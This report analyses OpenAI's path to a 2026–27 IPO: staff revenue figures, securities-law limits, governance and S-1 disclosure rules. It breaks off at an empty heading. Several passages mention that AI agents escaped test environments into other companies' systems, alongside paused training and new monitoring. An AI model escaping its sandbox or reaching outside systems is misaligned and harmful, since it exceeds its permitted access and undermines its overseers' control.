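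The company was also losing senior people. Fidji Simo, whom Friar had reported to since 2025, gave up her product role in July to focus on her health. In the second week of August, Brad Lightcap, a longtime executive and former chief operating officer, said he was leaving to start something new. Two days later, Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left after eight months in the job. OpenAI hired a cybersecurity executive to replace her that week.

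Greg Brockman, the company's president, told CNBC that this much turnover was not "actually that atypical" and that people noticed it only because OpenAI attracts so much attention. OpenAI does attract a lot of attention, but it was also on its second chief revenue officer in under a year, just as it was preparing to defend a forecast of next year's sales to public investors. The chief revenue officer is the person who can best judge whether such a forecast is realistic. According to The Next Web, the departures had made some of OpenAI's backers nervous.

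### Checking the slides

According to figures Friar showed staff, OpenAI's run rate had risen 35% since the quarter began on 1 July, and its run rate from business customers had risen 50%. She also reported 20 million weekly users across Codex, the company's coding product, and ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks.

The 35% rise in run rate is compatible with a quarter in which revenue grew 18%. On 13 August Bloomberg had reported a run rate of more than $40 billion, a story that PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* summarised. If the run rate was $40 billion after a 35% rise, it was about $29.6 billion at the end of June. Four times second-quarter revenue is only $26.8 billion. That figure is lower because it averages April, May and June, while a run rate at the end of June reflects only the most recent sales, which are the highest in a growing company.

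OpenAI said in March that it was taking in $2 billion a month. If it took in $2.0 billion in April, $2.2 billion in May and a little under $2.5 billion in June, the total would match the reported $6.7 billion, and June's sales times twelve would come to just under $30 billion. In this plausible reconstruction, OpenAI hardly grew in April and then grew by about 11% a month, so growth would have picked up before the July models came out.

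Growth was faster still in July, when the run rate rose by more than 20%, Brockman had told staff. At 20% a month, it would have grown by 34% in the 50 days from 1 July to the meeting, almost exactly the figure on Friar's slide. The $40 billion figure was therefore probably the run rate in mid-August. If it had been the run rate at the end of July, June's would have been about $33 billion, and April's sales would have had to drop to around $1.7 billion to keep the quarter's total at $6.7 billion. Nobody has reported such a drop.

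The same numbers help explain a confusing remark Friar made at the July all-hands. She said, in Quartz's wording, that annualized recurring revenue in July had already exceeded the second quarter's total, adding, "And Q2 was no slouch." Taken literally, the comparison is trivial, because a yearly rate of $35 billion is bound to exceed three months' sales. She more likely meant that the run rate had grown more in July than in the whole second quarter. It rose by roughly $5.9 billion in July and $5.6 billion between March and June, so that claim would be narrowly true.

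The 50% growth in revenue from business customers is also plausible. According to Huxiu, that revenue grew by 32% in July, so it needed to grow by only about another 14% by 19 August, a slightly slower pace. Business sales made up a little over 40% of OpenAI's revenue in June. If they grew by half and total revenue grew by 35%, the remaining 60% must have grown by about 25% in seven weeks. That is more surprising, because most of the remainder is ChatGPT subscriptions, and Wheatley had just written that ChatGPT's growth had stalled. Perhaps the number of users had stalled but more of them had started paying. Bloomberg's sources mentioned gains from subscriptions and from a new advertising business. Some programmers may also pay for Codex through a personal ChatGPT plan, in which case OpenAI might count them as consumers.

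The 20 million users are harder to interpret. They amount to about 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and a weekly user may pay nothing.

So the slides were consistent with what OpenAI had told its investors, and they implied a much better third quarter. Even if sales had stopped growing on the day of the meeting, revenue for July to September would have been a little over $9 billion, nearly 40% more than in the second quarter. OpenAI was also growing faster than Anthropic in percentage terms. Its run rate rose 35% in seven weeks, while Anthropic's rose 38% in two to three months, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion at the end of July. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) relayed the $65 billion figure.

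None of the three figures measured costs. In late July OpenAI had cut the prices of two of its new models, GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. After an 80% cut, customers must use a model five times as much to bring in the same revenue, and OpenAI pays for the computing power behind all of that use. A company can raise its run rate this way while losing more money. Staff could not have worked out from these slides whether the $12.3 billion loss was shrinking.

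### "Another fundraise"

Friar's description of the IPO is partly right. In an IPO, as in a private round, a company sells new shares for cash, which shrinks existing owners' stakes. Some of the buyers would also be the same, since Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and BlackRock funds all bought shares in March. Friar has just closed the largest private round in history and might well see a listing as the next round.

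But a listing, unlike a private round, would permanently change how the company operates. OpenAI would have to report every three months and publish audited accounts, which its customers, suppliers and competitors could read. The second-quarter figures became public in August because somebody leaked them to the Wall Street Journal. If OpenAI had been listed, it would have had to publish them itself and explain why the loss had grown.

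It would also have a new share price every trading day. In August, OpenAI was still using its March valuation of $852 billion, despite a disappointing quarter and the loss of three senior executives. Nobody knows how investors would have reacted to that news, but a June report that OpenAI might list later than expected was enough to send SoftBank's shares down by as much as 13%. Friar had seen share prices react to news at Square and Nextdoor.

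An IPO would also widen the range of buyers, because private rounds are mostly closed to people who are not wealthy. In April, Friar had told CNBC that OpenAI might set aside part of an IPO for small investors, according to Business Today's *OpenAI IPO strategy to include retail investors, says CFO Sarah Friar* (2026). Disclosure rules exist largely for the benefit of small investors, who cannot question management in private or negotiate special terms.

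Friar's reported warning to colleagues in the spring is the best evidence that she knew the difference between raising money and being a public company. She told them that OpenAI's internal controls were not good enough for a public company, though they had evidently been good enough for the company to raise $122 billion shortly before.

Whether the March money gave OpenAI flexibility depends on how fast it was spending. The Next Web concluded that the company "does not need the cash an IPO would raise", and quoted the investor Sam Lessin of Slow Ventures, who thought it "probably can stay private". At the second quarter's rate, operating losses would use up the $122 billion in about ten quarters. But the quarterly loss had just grown by $3 billion. If it kept growing by that much each quarter, losses from April 2026 would total nearly $119 billion by the end of September 2027.

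This estimate is crude because an operating loss includes share-based pay, which uses no cash, and leaves out much of what a company spends on equipment. OpenAI also had other money in the bank. Still, the estimate suggests that the March round gave OpenAI about a year to choose when to go public, and that it would then need another large sum. HSBC had projected that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of the money it needed by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). Friar claimed only flexibility "on timing", in The Next Web's paraphrase, which seems fair.

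### What a date means to staff

The staff had a financial interest in the listing date because OpenAI pays them partly in shares, which they earn gradually, or "vest", by staying at the company. They cannot sell those shares on an exchange until OpenAI goes public, and a private company can usually block sales to outsiders.

Amazon's contract priced OpenAI shares at about $688 each, so an engineer's 1,000 vested shares were worth about $688,000 on paper. Friar's 2027 date gave that engineer a rough idea of when it might be possible to sell them. With an ordinary 180-day lock-up, the engineer could sell in early July 2027 if OpenAI listed in the first days of January 2027, but not until June 2028 if it listed in mid-December. That range of almost a year matters to someone planning to buy a house. The share price could also change a great deal in that time, and the lock-up would prevent the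 engineer from selling while it fell.

In the meantime, OpenAI has let staff sell shares through tender offers, in which the company finds investors to buy at a fixed price and decides who may sell and how much. US rules require each offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, to give employees time to decide. The money goes to the employees, not the company. In November 2024 SoftBank bought about $1.5 billion of shares this way, at a valuation of $157 billion. In October 2025 current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion to a group that included SoftBank, Thrive and T. Rowe Price. OpenAI would have let them sell up to $10.3 billion.

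Those who kept their shares did better, at least on paper, because investors in the round announced in February valued the existing shares at $730 billion, 46% more than the October buyers had. *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (Axios, June 2026) reported that the company was working towards another tender offer.

Regular tender offers make a late IPO easier for staff to accept, but they are a poor substitute for a public market. The company chooses when to hold them and can stop, and employees have no part in negotiating the price.

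A listing date also helps a company keep staff. Few employees want to leave when their shares are about to vest and become saleable, as Fortune pointed out in January, and the prospect can attract recruits too. The effect wears off once the lock-up ends and staff can sell their shares and leave. For OpenAI in August, the more immediate problem was Anthropic, which competes for many of the same researchers. If Anthropic listed first, it could soon offer them shares with a known price and sale date. Friar's "we are running our own race" makes sense as an answer to employees who were making that comparison. Her firm "will be" does too, since "it may be a while", the phrase in OpenAI's June notice, would have given them little reason to wait.

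### What the law allows an executive to say

The Securities Act of 1933 prohibits a company from offering shares until it has filed a registration statement, and a confidential draft does not count. After the public filing, the company may offer shares but not sell them yet. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that its shares "may not be sold until" the registration takes effect.

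"Offer" here is broad enough to include publicity that never mentions a price but could get investors excited about a coming sale. Lawyers call such publicity "gun-jumping". The ban is meant to ensure that investors form their first impression from the prospectus, with its audited accounts and list of risks, rather than from a flattering interview.

Rule 135, which OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on in June, makes an exception for short factual notices. A company may give its name, the type and amount of the securities, the purpose of the offering and its expected timing, but may not name the banks or describe how well the business is doing. Friar told staff that OpenAI expected to list in 2027 and that its run rate was up 35%. Under the rule, OpenAI could have put the first statement in a press release that afternoon, but not the second.

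None of the other exceptions neatly fits an all-hands meeting. A company may keep publishing the kind of factual information it normally gives its customers. It may also speak freely more than 30 days before it files publicly if it does not mention the offering, but Friar mentioned it. Testing-the-waters meetings are also lawful, which is how Anthropic could give its second-quarter figures to prospective investors, but only large professional investors may attend.

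An executive's remarks to staff about the state of the company are not usually an offer to sell shares. But if they leak, investors may read promotional figures that the company could not have given them directly. In August 2011, after the discount website Groupon had publicly filed for its IPO, its chief executive, Andrew Mason, sent employees a long email that praised the company's growth and answered press criticism of its finances. A reporter had the email within hours, and the SEC's staff questioned Groupon about it. Groupon did not list until November. The email was at most one cause of the delay, since the company also faced a falling stock market and questions about its accounting.

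In such a case, regulators can delay the offering until the publicity has faded, or get the company to put the remarks in its prospectus, where investors can sue over anything misleading. If a court later finds that the company broke the law, people who bought in the IPO may have up to a year to return their shares for what they paid.

Friar was in a safer position than Mason, who wrote his email weeks before Groupon hoped to start its roadshow. OpenAI's listing was probably at least four months away, and perhaps sixteen. By then investors would have several newer quarters to study, and a cooling-off period would do the company no harm. The risk would have been greater if OpenAI had acted on her "or sooner" and filed publicly that autumn.

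OpenAI's silence about the leak means little, since lawyers tell most companies in registration to say nothing. But Rule 135 would have let OpenAI announce the year officially, and it chose not to. Investors had a date from two people who had heard Friar speak. The company's only published statement on timing was still from June, when it said it had not decided.

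## Altman rules out 2026 and cites safety, September 2026

On 18 August, the day before Friar told staff that OpenAI might list sooner than 2027, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It said it had done so because its safeguards had to keep ahead of what its models could do. That summer, AI agents had repeatedly got out of their test environments and into other companies' systems, exposing weaknesses in how the industry ran its experiments.

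OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. On 7 August, OpenAI had also concluded that a new model, Astra, might have a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. That is the top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on which abilities call for which safeguards. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because most of it dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

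OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored, and said the security changes had delayed its research. But it wrote in a second post that the slowdown was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products", and Astra was on sale by early September.

OpenAI did not connect any of this to its listing. When Friar said "or sooner" the next day, the condition she attached was growth.

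### The resignation and the interview

Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that over the Labor Day weekend, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives".

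People in the field had discussed such fears for years. Musk had put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%, and Amodei at 10% to 25%. But Coxon's post reached a much larger audience. In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, Fortune's editor-in-chief, Shontell (2026), compared that week to February 2020, when the public began to take Covid seriously.

Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company might slow its most advanced work. On Saturday Amodei wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, and promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Altman and Musk later backed his call for a slowdown, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Chipmakers' shares fell on Monday 14 September in what a Fortune headline called an "AI doomsday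 trade".

Shontell interviewed Altman on Friday 11 September. He told her that, with so much happening on safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". When she asked whether he was ruling out 2026 in favour of 2027, he answered, "I would say not 2026." He said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), and on how companies and governments could cooperate. He was "happy to be able to do that as a private company". *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes that last remark more fully than Fortune did.

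He also said that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people could control it, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He told Shontell he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development.

Altman ruled out a 2026 listing 23 days after Friar told staff that OpenAI could go public in 2027 "or sooner". Estrada (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that this was the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list in 2026. Altman's answer was also less specific than Friar's statement, because he ruled out 2026 without committing to 2027. He said OpenAI would list when the business was ready and when the time was right given "what the moment is like in society with this technology". Nobody can say when a company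 has met the second condition, so Estrada wrote that the IPO might come "in 2027 or later".

### Safety, price or readiness

OpenAI's critics had already heard other reasons for the same date. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, counted three reasons (valuation, readiness and now safety) and concluded that the delay was not news. That is nearly right, because reports had pointed towards 2027 since June, but OpenAI had kept 2026 open until the interview.

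In June, reporters gave price as the reason for waiting, and Altman was reportedly holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI was heavily influenced at the time by SpaceX's shares, which had jumped after its listing and then quickly tumbled. Markets were still volatile in September, and the war with Iran had pushed up oil prices again.

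The weak second quarter had made a $1 trillion valuation harder to justify, especially beside Anthropic's results. Sales growth had since picked up, and Friar presented July's figures at a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned. But the most recent accounts in a prospectus for an October listing would have been those for the second quarter. Waiting until spring would let OpenAI show investors two more quarters, both probably much better, which gave it a financial reason to delay regardless of any worries about AI.

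In April, Friar was reportedly concerned about whether OpenAI was ready to go public. Bringing a company's controls up to the standard of a listed one takes many months, and nobody has reported that OpenAI finished the work over the summer. An executive is unlikely to tell a magazine that the company is waiting because it isn't ready or because investors won't pay enough.

Safety is a more respectable reason for delay than either of these, which made Garfinkle (2026) suspicious of it in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. She thought the fears were valid but wondered whether Altman found it easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present concerns. She noted that investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and that their chance to cash out now looked far off.

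Altman had made this argument before September. In June 2023 he told an audience in Abu Dhabi that once OpenAI developed superintelligence, it would probably make decisions that public investors "would view very strangely", and that he did not want Wall Street to sue him over them, according to Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*. In his June 2026 message telling staff to expect an IPO within a year, he added that the faster AI seemed likely to improve itself, "the more it could be advantageous to delay an IPO", as PYMNTS reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* gave a more commercial explanation for that message, which was that Anthropic was growing faster, OpenAI was still burning cash, and listing then might have lowered its valuation.

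The order of events in August counts against the simplest safety explanation, that safety work ruled out a 2026 listing. Friar knew about that work and the paused training when she told staff that a 2026 listing was possible. If 2026 had already been ruled out, she had no reason to say "or sooner", unless she was trying to keep staff hopeful. The biggest change between her remark and Altman's interview was in the public mood, and it is also difficult to sell shares to an alarmed public. "An ill-advised moment to go public" could mean that OpenAI needed freedom to be careful, or that the offering would have gone badly.

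Altman may also have given up very little by ruling out 2026, since OpenAI had only about a month left to publish an S-1 based on its June accounts.

Price and readiness probably explain most of the delay, since both were on record months earlier, while the alarm explains why Altman announced it when he did. Outsiders will be able to test this later, because OpenAI must publish its earlier drafts along with its S-1, and the SEC releases its comment letters and the company's replies after an offering. Altman's account will be more believable if the dates show that OpenAI revised its draft quickly until early September and then stopped. If the work had already stalled in July, something else was holding it up.

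The prospectus would also help to test Friar's reported doubts, because companies normally disclose serious known flaws in their controls there. If OpenAI listed soon after investors valued it at $1 trillion, with its largest training run still on hold and no agreement among the AI companies, that would suggest price had influenced the timing. The best evidence for the safety explanation would be a delay that was clearly to OpenAI's disadvantage. For example, OpenAI could say in advance what safety work it had to finish before listing, which Altman did not do, and then turn down a good price because that work was unfinished.

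### Who can make OpenAI hold back a model

Altman's reason for staying private assumes that a listed OpenAI would find it harder to delay or withhold a dangerous model. That depends partly on what the law requires of its directors.

OpenAI Group is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024), its board must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law does not set how much weight each should have. A court will generally accept the directors' decision if they were informed, had no personal stake in it, and a sensible person could approve it.

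Only shareholders with enough shares can take the directors to court over this balance. Under the same part of the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. A member of the public who believes that OpenAI has released a dangerous model therefore cannot sue the board for neglecting its mission.

A listing would let more shareholders sue. Under Delaware Statutes' *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*, shareholders of a private company who sue must together own at least 2% of its shares. At the March valuation, 2% of OpenAI is worth about $17 billion, so Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and the Foundation could each sue alone, but almost nobody else could. In a listed company, shareholders need only 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At the price in Amazon's contract, $2 million is about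 2,900 shares, so three engineers with 1,000 shares each could sue together.

Some of those new plaintiffs might complain that the board had sacrificed profit to caution. Others might complain that it had neglected safety, and a campaign group with $2 million to invest could buy enough shares to sue on those grounds. Either kind of plaintiff would struggle to win because the law gives directors wide freedom. Even so, defending a case is expensive, and directors may have to hand over internal documents.

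OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two attorneys general go further on safety than the general law does. In its memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025), OpenAI agreed to a charter provision that requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues.

That largely answers the fear Altman described in 2023. If OpenAI withheld a model because it was dangerous, and shareholders sued over the lost profit, the directors could reply that the charter forbade them to consider profit. But somebody has to decide what counts as a safety issue. A company may delay a model because it is dangerous, unreliable and too expensive to run, and shareholders could argue that the real reason was unreliability or expense. The charter also has no bearing on suits that accuse the company of misleading investors.

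Shareholders who disliked a delay could not vote out the board either, because only the Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors. The memorandum restricts charter changes, including those made by merger, that would single out the Foundation's special class of stock for harm. Unless the Foundation gave up these rights, IPO investors would have no say in who runs the company. The Foundation's safety committee would keep its power to stop a release, a power Delaware's attorney general confirmed in a statement that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

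Delaware also wanted the two boards to overlap less. One of its conditions, set out in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), required a second Foundation director to be off the company's board within a year, by 28 October 2026. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes, which would presumably include a listing that created new classes of shares.

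The attorneys general can enforce these promises without owning shares, which makes them the most important outsiders in the arrangement. Not For Private Gain quotes Delaware's Kathleen Jennings as saying her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". A listing would not reduce their powers, but they would need the will and the technical knowledge to challenge a decision about a model, probably after OpenAI had made it.

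Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calls the Foundation's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did fire Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. At the time, staff were waiting to sell shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal had put the sale in doubt. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not keep him out, even though OpenAI had no public shareholders.

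### Would public shareholders make it worse?

Altman told Fortune that OpenAI had to be free to choose things "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", Ma reported.

Public investors could put pressure on OpenAI even without votes. If it postponed a model after listing, its share price would react the same day. A 5% fall from the March valuation would erase about $43 billion, including more than $9 billion of the Foundation's wealth. Staff savings would shrink, and some staff might leave for a competitor. The directors may not weigh any of this when they decide a safety issue, but they would know about it, and so would the managers who decide which problems to bring to them.

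Altman weakened his own case in the same interview. He said OpenAI had put up with its "incredibly complicated structure" for so long in order to be able to make such decisions. If the structure protects those decisions from shareholders, it should still do so after a listing, and if it doesn't, OpenAI's existing shareholders are a problem too. He could answer that a legal right is easier to use when no share price is falling. That is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than saying OpenAI has to stay private to be safe.

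Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September and Anthropic went public two months later, so he evidently saw no conflict between caution and a listing.

Others have argued that going public makes companies behave better, though they were discussing large private companies in general. Renee Jones, a law professor who later ran the SEC division that reviews registration statements, argued in 2017 that start-ups that stayed private too long escaped the scrutiny that keeps founders in check. Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, warned in a 2021 speech that investors and the public knew too little about the biggest private companies, and wanted the SEC to consider making more of them report publicly.

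Their argument would apply to OpenAI roughly as follows. The company chose whether to publish its August post and what to put in it. If it were listed, it would have to describe its main risks in documents it is legally liable for. If it told investors that it never released a model without a convincing safety case, then released one without it, and the model caused harm and the shares fell, investors could sue and lawyers could go through the internal messages. Executives who expect that have a reason to check that their safety claims are true, or at least to make fewer of them.

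Boeing is a sobering test of this idea. It had been a listed company, with public disclosures, for decades when it rushed out the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's directors later settled a shareholder suit over their oversight of safety for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and the company paid the SEC $200 million for misleading investors about the plane. Such liability may make the next board more careful, but it comes after the harm, and most of the money goes to people who lost money on the shares.

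A listing would probably do little to change OpenAI's formal powers to withhold a model. It would add a daily share price and a duty to tell the truth about risks, and the share price would affect the company faster. But OpenAI's need for revenue does not come mainly from public shareholders. If the Oracle contract does cost $60 billion a year from 2027, as Rolfes calculated, OpenAI will need new models to sell whether it is listed or not.

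## What a company must disclose to go public

Until the autumn of 2026, almost every number outsiders had for OpenAI or Anthropic came from someone who chose to release it. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* says that by September, Anthropic had published only run rates from its income statement. Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, said that outsiders still lacked audited earnings, gross margin, cash flow and any measure of how much the company depended on its largest customers.

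Readers could fill some of the gaps from other companies' filings. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors pieced together much of Anthropic's financial position from the reports of companies that sell it computing power or own its shares. Amazon's filings similarly revealed the terms of its investment in OpenAI. But this method only works for deals big enough for the other company to report, and it reveals little about ordinary customers.

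OpenAI and Anthropic calculated their run rates slightly differently, and no accounting rule governs either formula. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, both companies multiplied four weeks of revenue by 13, but Anthropic used a separate calculation for monthly subscriptions, multiplying that revenue by 12.

A company that wants to list has to publish a Form S-1. The form contains the prospectus and a second part, with exhibits, that the company must file with the SEC but does not have to deliver to investors, according to the SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* Regulation S-X covers the accounts, and Regulation S-K covers nearly everything else. The company must also include any other information needed to keep the required parts from misleading readers, the SEC adds.

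### Three years of audited accounts

The SEC lets small and young companies disclose less. An "emerging growth company", which has annual revenue below $1.235 billion, needs only two years of audited accounts for its IPO. On the cover of its S-1, Anthropic did not tick the box for emerging growth companies or the one for smaller companies. OpenAI is even further from qualifying, since it took in $1.235 billion about every eleven days at its August run rate.

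Under the full disclosure rules, a company must provide balance sheets for the last two year-ends and three years of income and cash-flow statements, according to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017). It must also provide unaudited accounts for the current year to date, with the same period of the previous year for comparison. If OpenAI lists in the spring of 2027, buyers will see full-year results for 2024, 2025 and 2026.

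An accounting firm overseen by the US audit regulator must examine the company's annual accounts and sign an opinion that they are fair in all important respects. The leaked quarterly figures came with no such opinion. Auditors test samples and can miss problems, but they check whether sales happened and whether the company recorded them in the right period.

The cash-flow statement may be the most useful part for estimating how long OpenAI's money will last. OpenAI's cash outflow in the second quarter may have been much smaller or much larger than the $12.3 billion operating loss it reported to investors, because of share-based pay and spending on equipment.

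A company may publish "adjusted" figures, but it has to show the nearest official figure at least as prominently and list every difference between the two. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, Axios, 2026) warned readers to distrust claims of profit from OpenAI or Anthropic until they came with proper financial documents, because Anthropic's reported second-quarter profit had left out share-based pay.

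### Management's explanation and the risk factors

In the section after the accounts, called management's discussion and analysis, the company must explain why its results changed. If revenue rose, it must describe how much of the rise came from higher prices, higher sales volume or new products. OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80% in July 2026, and nobody outside the company knows whether customers' use then grew enough to make up for it. OpenAI would have to address this in its prospectus if the effect on revenue was large.

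Managers must also describe the trends they know about and say how the company will pay its bills over the next year and beyond. OpenAI would almost certainly have to disclose a contract that might cost $60 billion a year. If it publishes operating figures such as weekly users, the SEC expects it, under guidance from 2020, to define them and to disclose any change in how it counts them. A reader could then find out whether the 20 million weekly users on Friar's slide included people who paid nothing.

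Risk factors are perhaps the easiest part of a prospectus to read too much into. Companies have reason to include too many, because investors can sue over a missing warning but not over an unnecessary one. Readers can therefore infer little from an AI developer's warning of catastrophe about how likely its managers think one is. Specific details are more useful, such as which supplier could halt OpenAI's work, or whether the OpenAI Foundation could stop a release that the company's sales forecast depends on.

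A company can also get into trouble by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 because it had warned investors that others might misuse its users' data when it already knew that a developer had done so. AI agents got out of their test environments several times in the summer of 2026, and an AI company whose agents had done this would run a similar risk if it told investors only that it might happen.

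### Customers, insiders and lawsuits

If a customer brings in 10% or more of revenue, the company must disclose the amount in its accounts. It need not name the customer, although Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* suggested otherwise. According to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, Anthropic's draft prospectus, which Reuters obtained in late September, mentioned two such customers without naming either. OpenAI earns much of its money from individual subscribers, so it may have no customer that large apart from a partner such as Microsoft.

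Regulation S-K also requires a list of deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive, a close relative of one, or a holder of more than 5% of the shares had a significant interest. In an S-1, the list covers three years. For most start-ups it contains a few consulting fees and loans. OpenAI's would be far larger, because Microsoft, SoftBank and probably Amazon each own more than 5%, and Microsoft and Amazon also sell OpenAI computing power. Readers could see in one place how much of the money OpenAI raised from its shareholders goes back to them.

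The list should also cover OpenAI's deals with companies Altman has invested in, but the rule exempts a deal if his only interest in it is a stake of less than 10% in the other company. Altman held nearly 9% of Reddit when it went public in March 2024, and OpenAI signed a content deal with Reddit two months later. OpenAI said at the time that its independent directors had approved the deal. Under the exemption, OpenAI might not have to list it.

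The prospectus gives the pay of the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executives. It omits the pay of researchers who do not run part of the company, even if they earn more than the executives, as some at an AI developer may well do. A separate table shows how many shares each director, senior executive and holder of more than 5% owns. That table would settle how much the Foundation owns and whether Altman still has no shares.

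The company must describe any important lawsuit, including any that it knows a government is preparing. OpenAI would have to include the copyright case that The New York Times brought in 2023. If the company thinks it will probably lose a case and can estimate the cost, it must record the loss in its accounts straight away. Companies dislike this because it shows the other side what they expect to pay, and they often say they cannot estimate the cost yet.

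### Contracts for computing power

A company must file its important contracts as exhibits, unless they are the kind that similar businesses ordinarily sign. Even those must be filed if the business depends heavily on them, so an AI developer's largest cloud and chip deals are hard to leave out. Hamilton & Associates' *Guide to Preparing SEC Form S-1* (2026) lists building a complete exhibit index among the main steps in preparing the form, along with the audit and the replies to the SEC.

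The notes to the accounts must also list the payments the company is committed to making in future years. These can be very different from the totals in press releases. Suppose a developer announces a five-year contract to rent computers for $100 billion, or $20 billion a year. If it must pay whether or not it uses the computers, it is committed to the whole $100 billion. But if it can cancel on 90 days' notice, its commitment at any moment is only about $5 billion.

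Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found that Anthropic's S-1 distinguishes the contracts the company can cancel from those it must pay for regardless. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, noted a 90-day notice period in Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX. The same information about OpenAI would do much to settle the disagreement between Rolfes and Munster over whether OpenAI's obligations can shrink.

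Readers can compare a company's commitments to its suppliers with its customers' commitments to it. Accounting rules require a company to disclose revenue it has under contract but has not yet earned, with some exceptions for short contracts and for customers who pay by usage. An AI developer with ten-year commitments to suppliers and customers who pay month by month bears all the risk if demand falls. Kahn (2026) made this mismatch his main point about Anthropic in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

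### How old the accounts may be

The company's newest accounts must be no more than 134 days old when the registration statement takes effect, and the same limit generally applies each time the company files a version of the statement, according to Deloitte's *2.4 Financial Statement Periods Presented*. Third-quarter accounts can be used slightly longer, until 45 days after the year ends, after which the company needs audited accounts for the full year.

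For companies with a calendar year, the 45th day after year-end is 14 February. In 2027 that is a Sunday and the Monday is a public holiday, so the deadline moves to Tuesday 16 February (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). The audited accounts for 2025 become too old then too, because a company going public must have audited accounts no more than one year and 45 days old, under the regulation that FindLaw reproduces. The Kirkland & Ellis calendar ends in May 2027, but the same day counts give the later deadlines.

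| Registration takes effect in 2027 | Newest accounts required |
|---|---|
| 1 January to 16 February | January to September 2026, unaudited |
| 17 February to 14 May | All of 2026, audited |
| 15 May to 12 August | Audited 2026, plus first quarter of 2027 |
| 13 August to 12 November | Audited 2026, plus first half of 2027 |
| 13 November to 31 December | Audited 2026, plus first nine months of 2027 |

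OpenAI can therefore list in 2027 without audited 2026 figures only if it does so by 16 February. It must publish its S-1 at least 15 days before the roadshow, so even with a one-week roadshow it would have to publish by about 25 January. If its auditors finished before the shares went on sale, it would have to include the audited figures anyway. After 16 February it would have to wait for the audit, and a company's first audit to this standard and at this speed could easily run into March or April.

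Anthropic's filing is an example of the limit. The company published its S-1 on 26 October with accounts up to June, which it could use until 12 November. Some people accused it of hiding a weaker third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought this was unfair because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, and he expected the next version to include the third-quarter accounts. In the meantime, Anthropic gave third-quarter revenue only as a multiple of revenue in late 2024, from which Cape Fear Advisors calculated the amount.

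### Changes the SEC proposed in 2026

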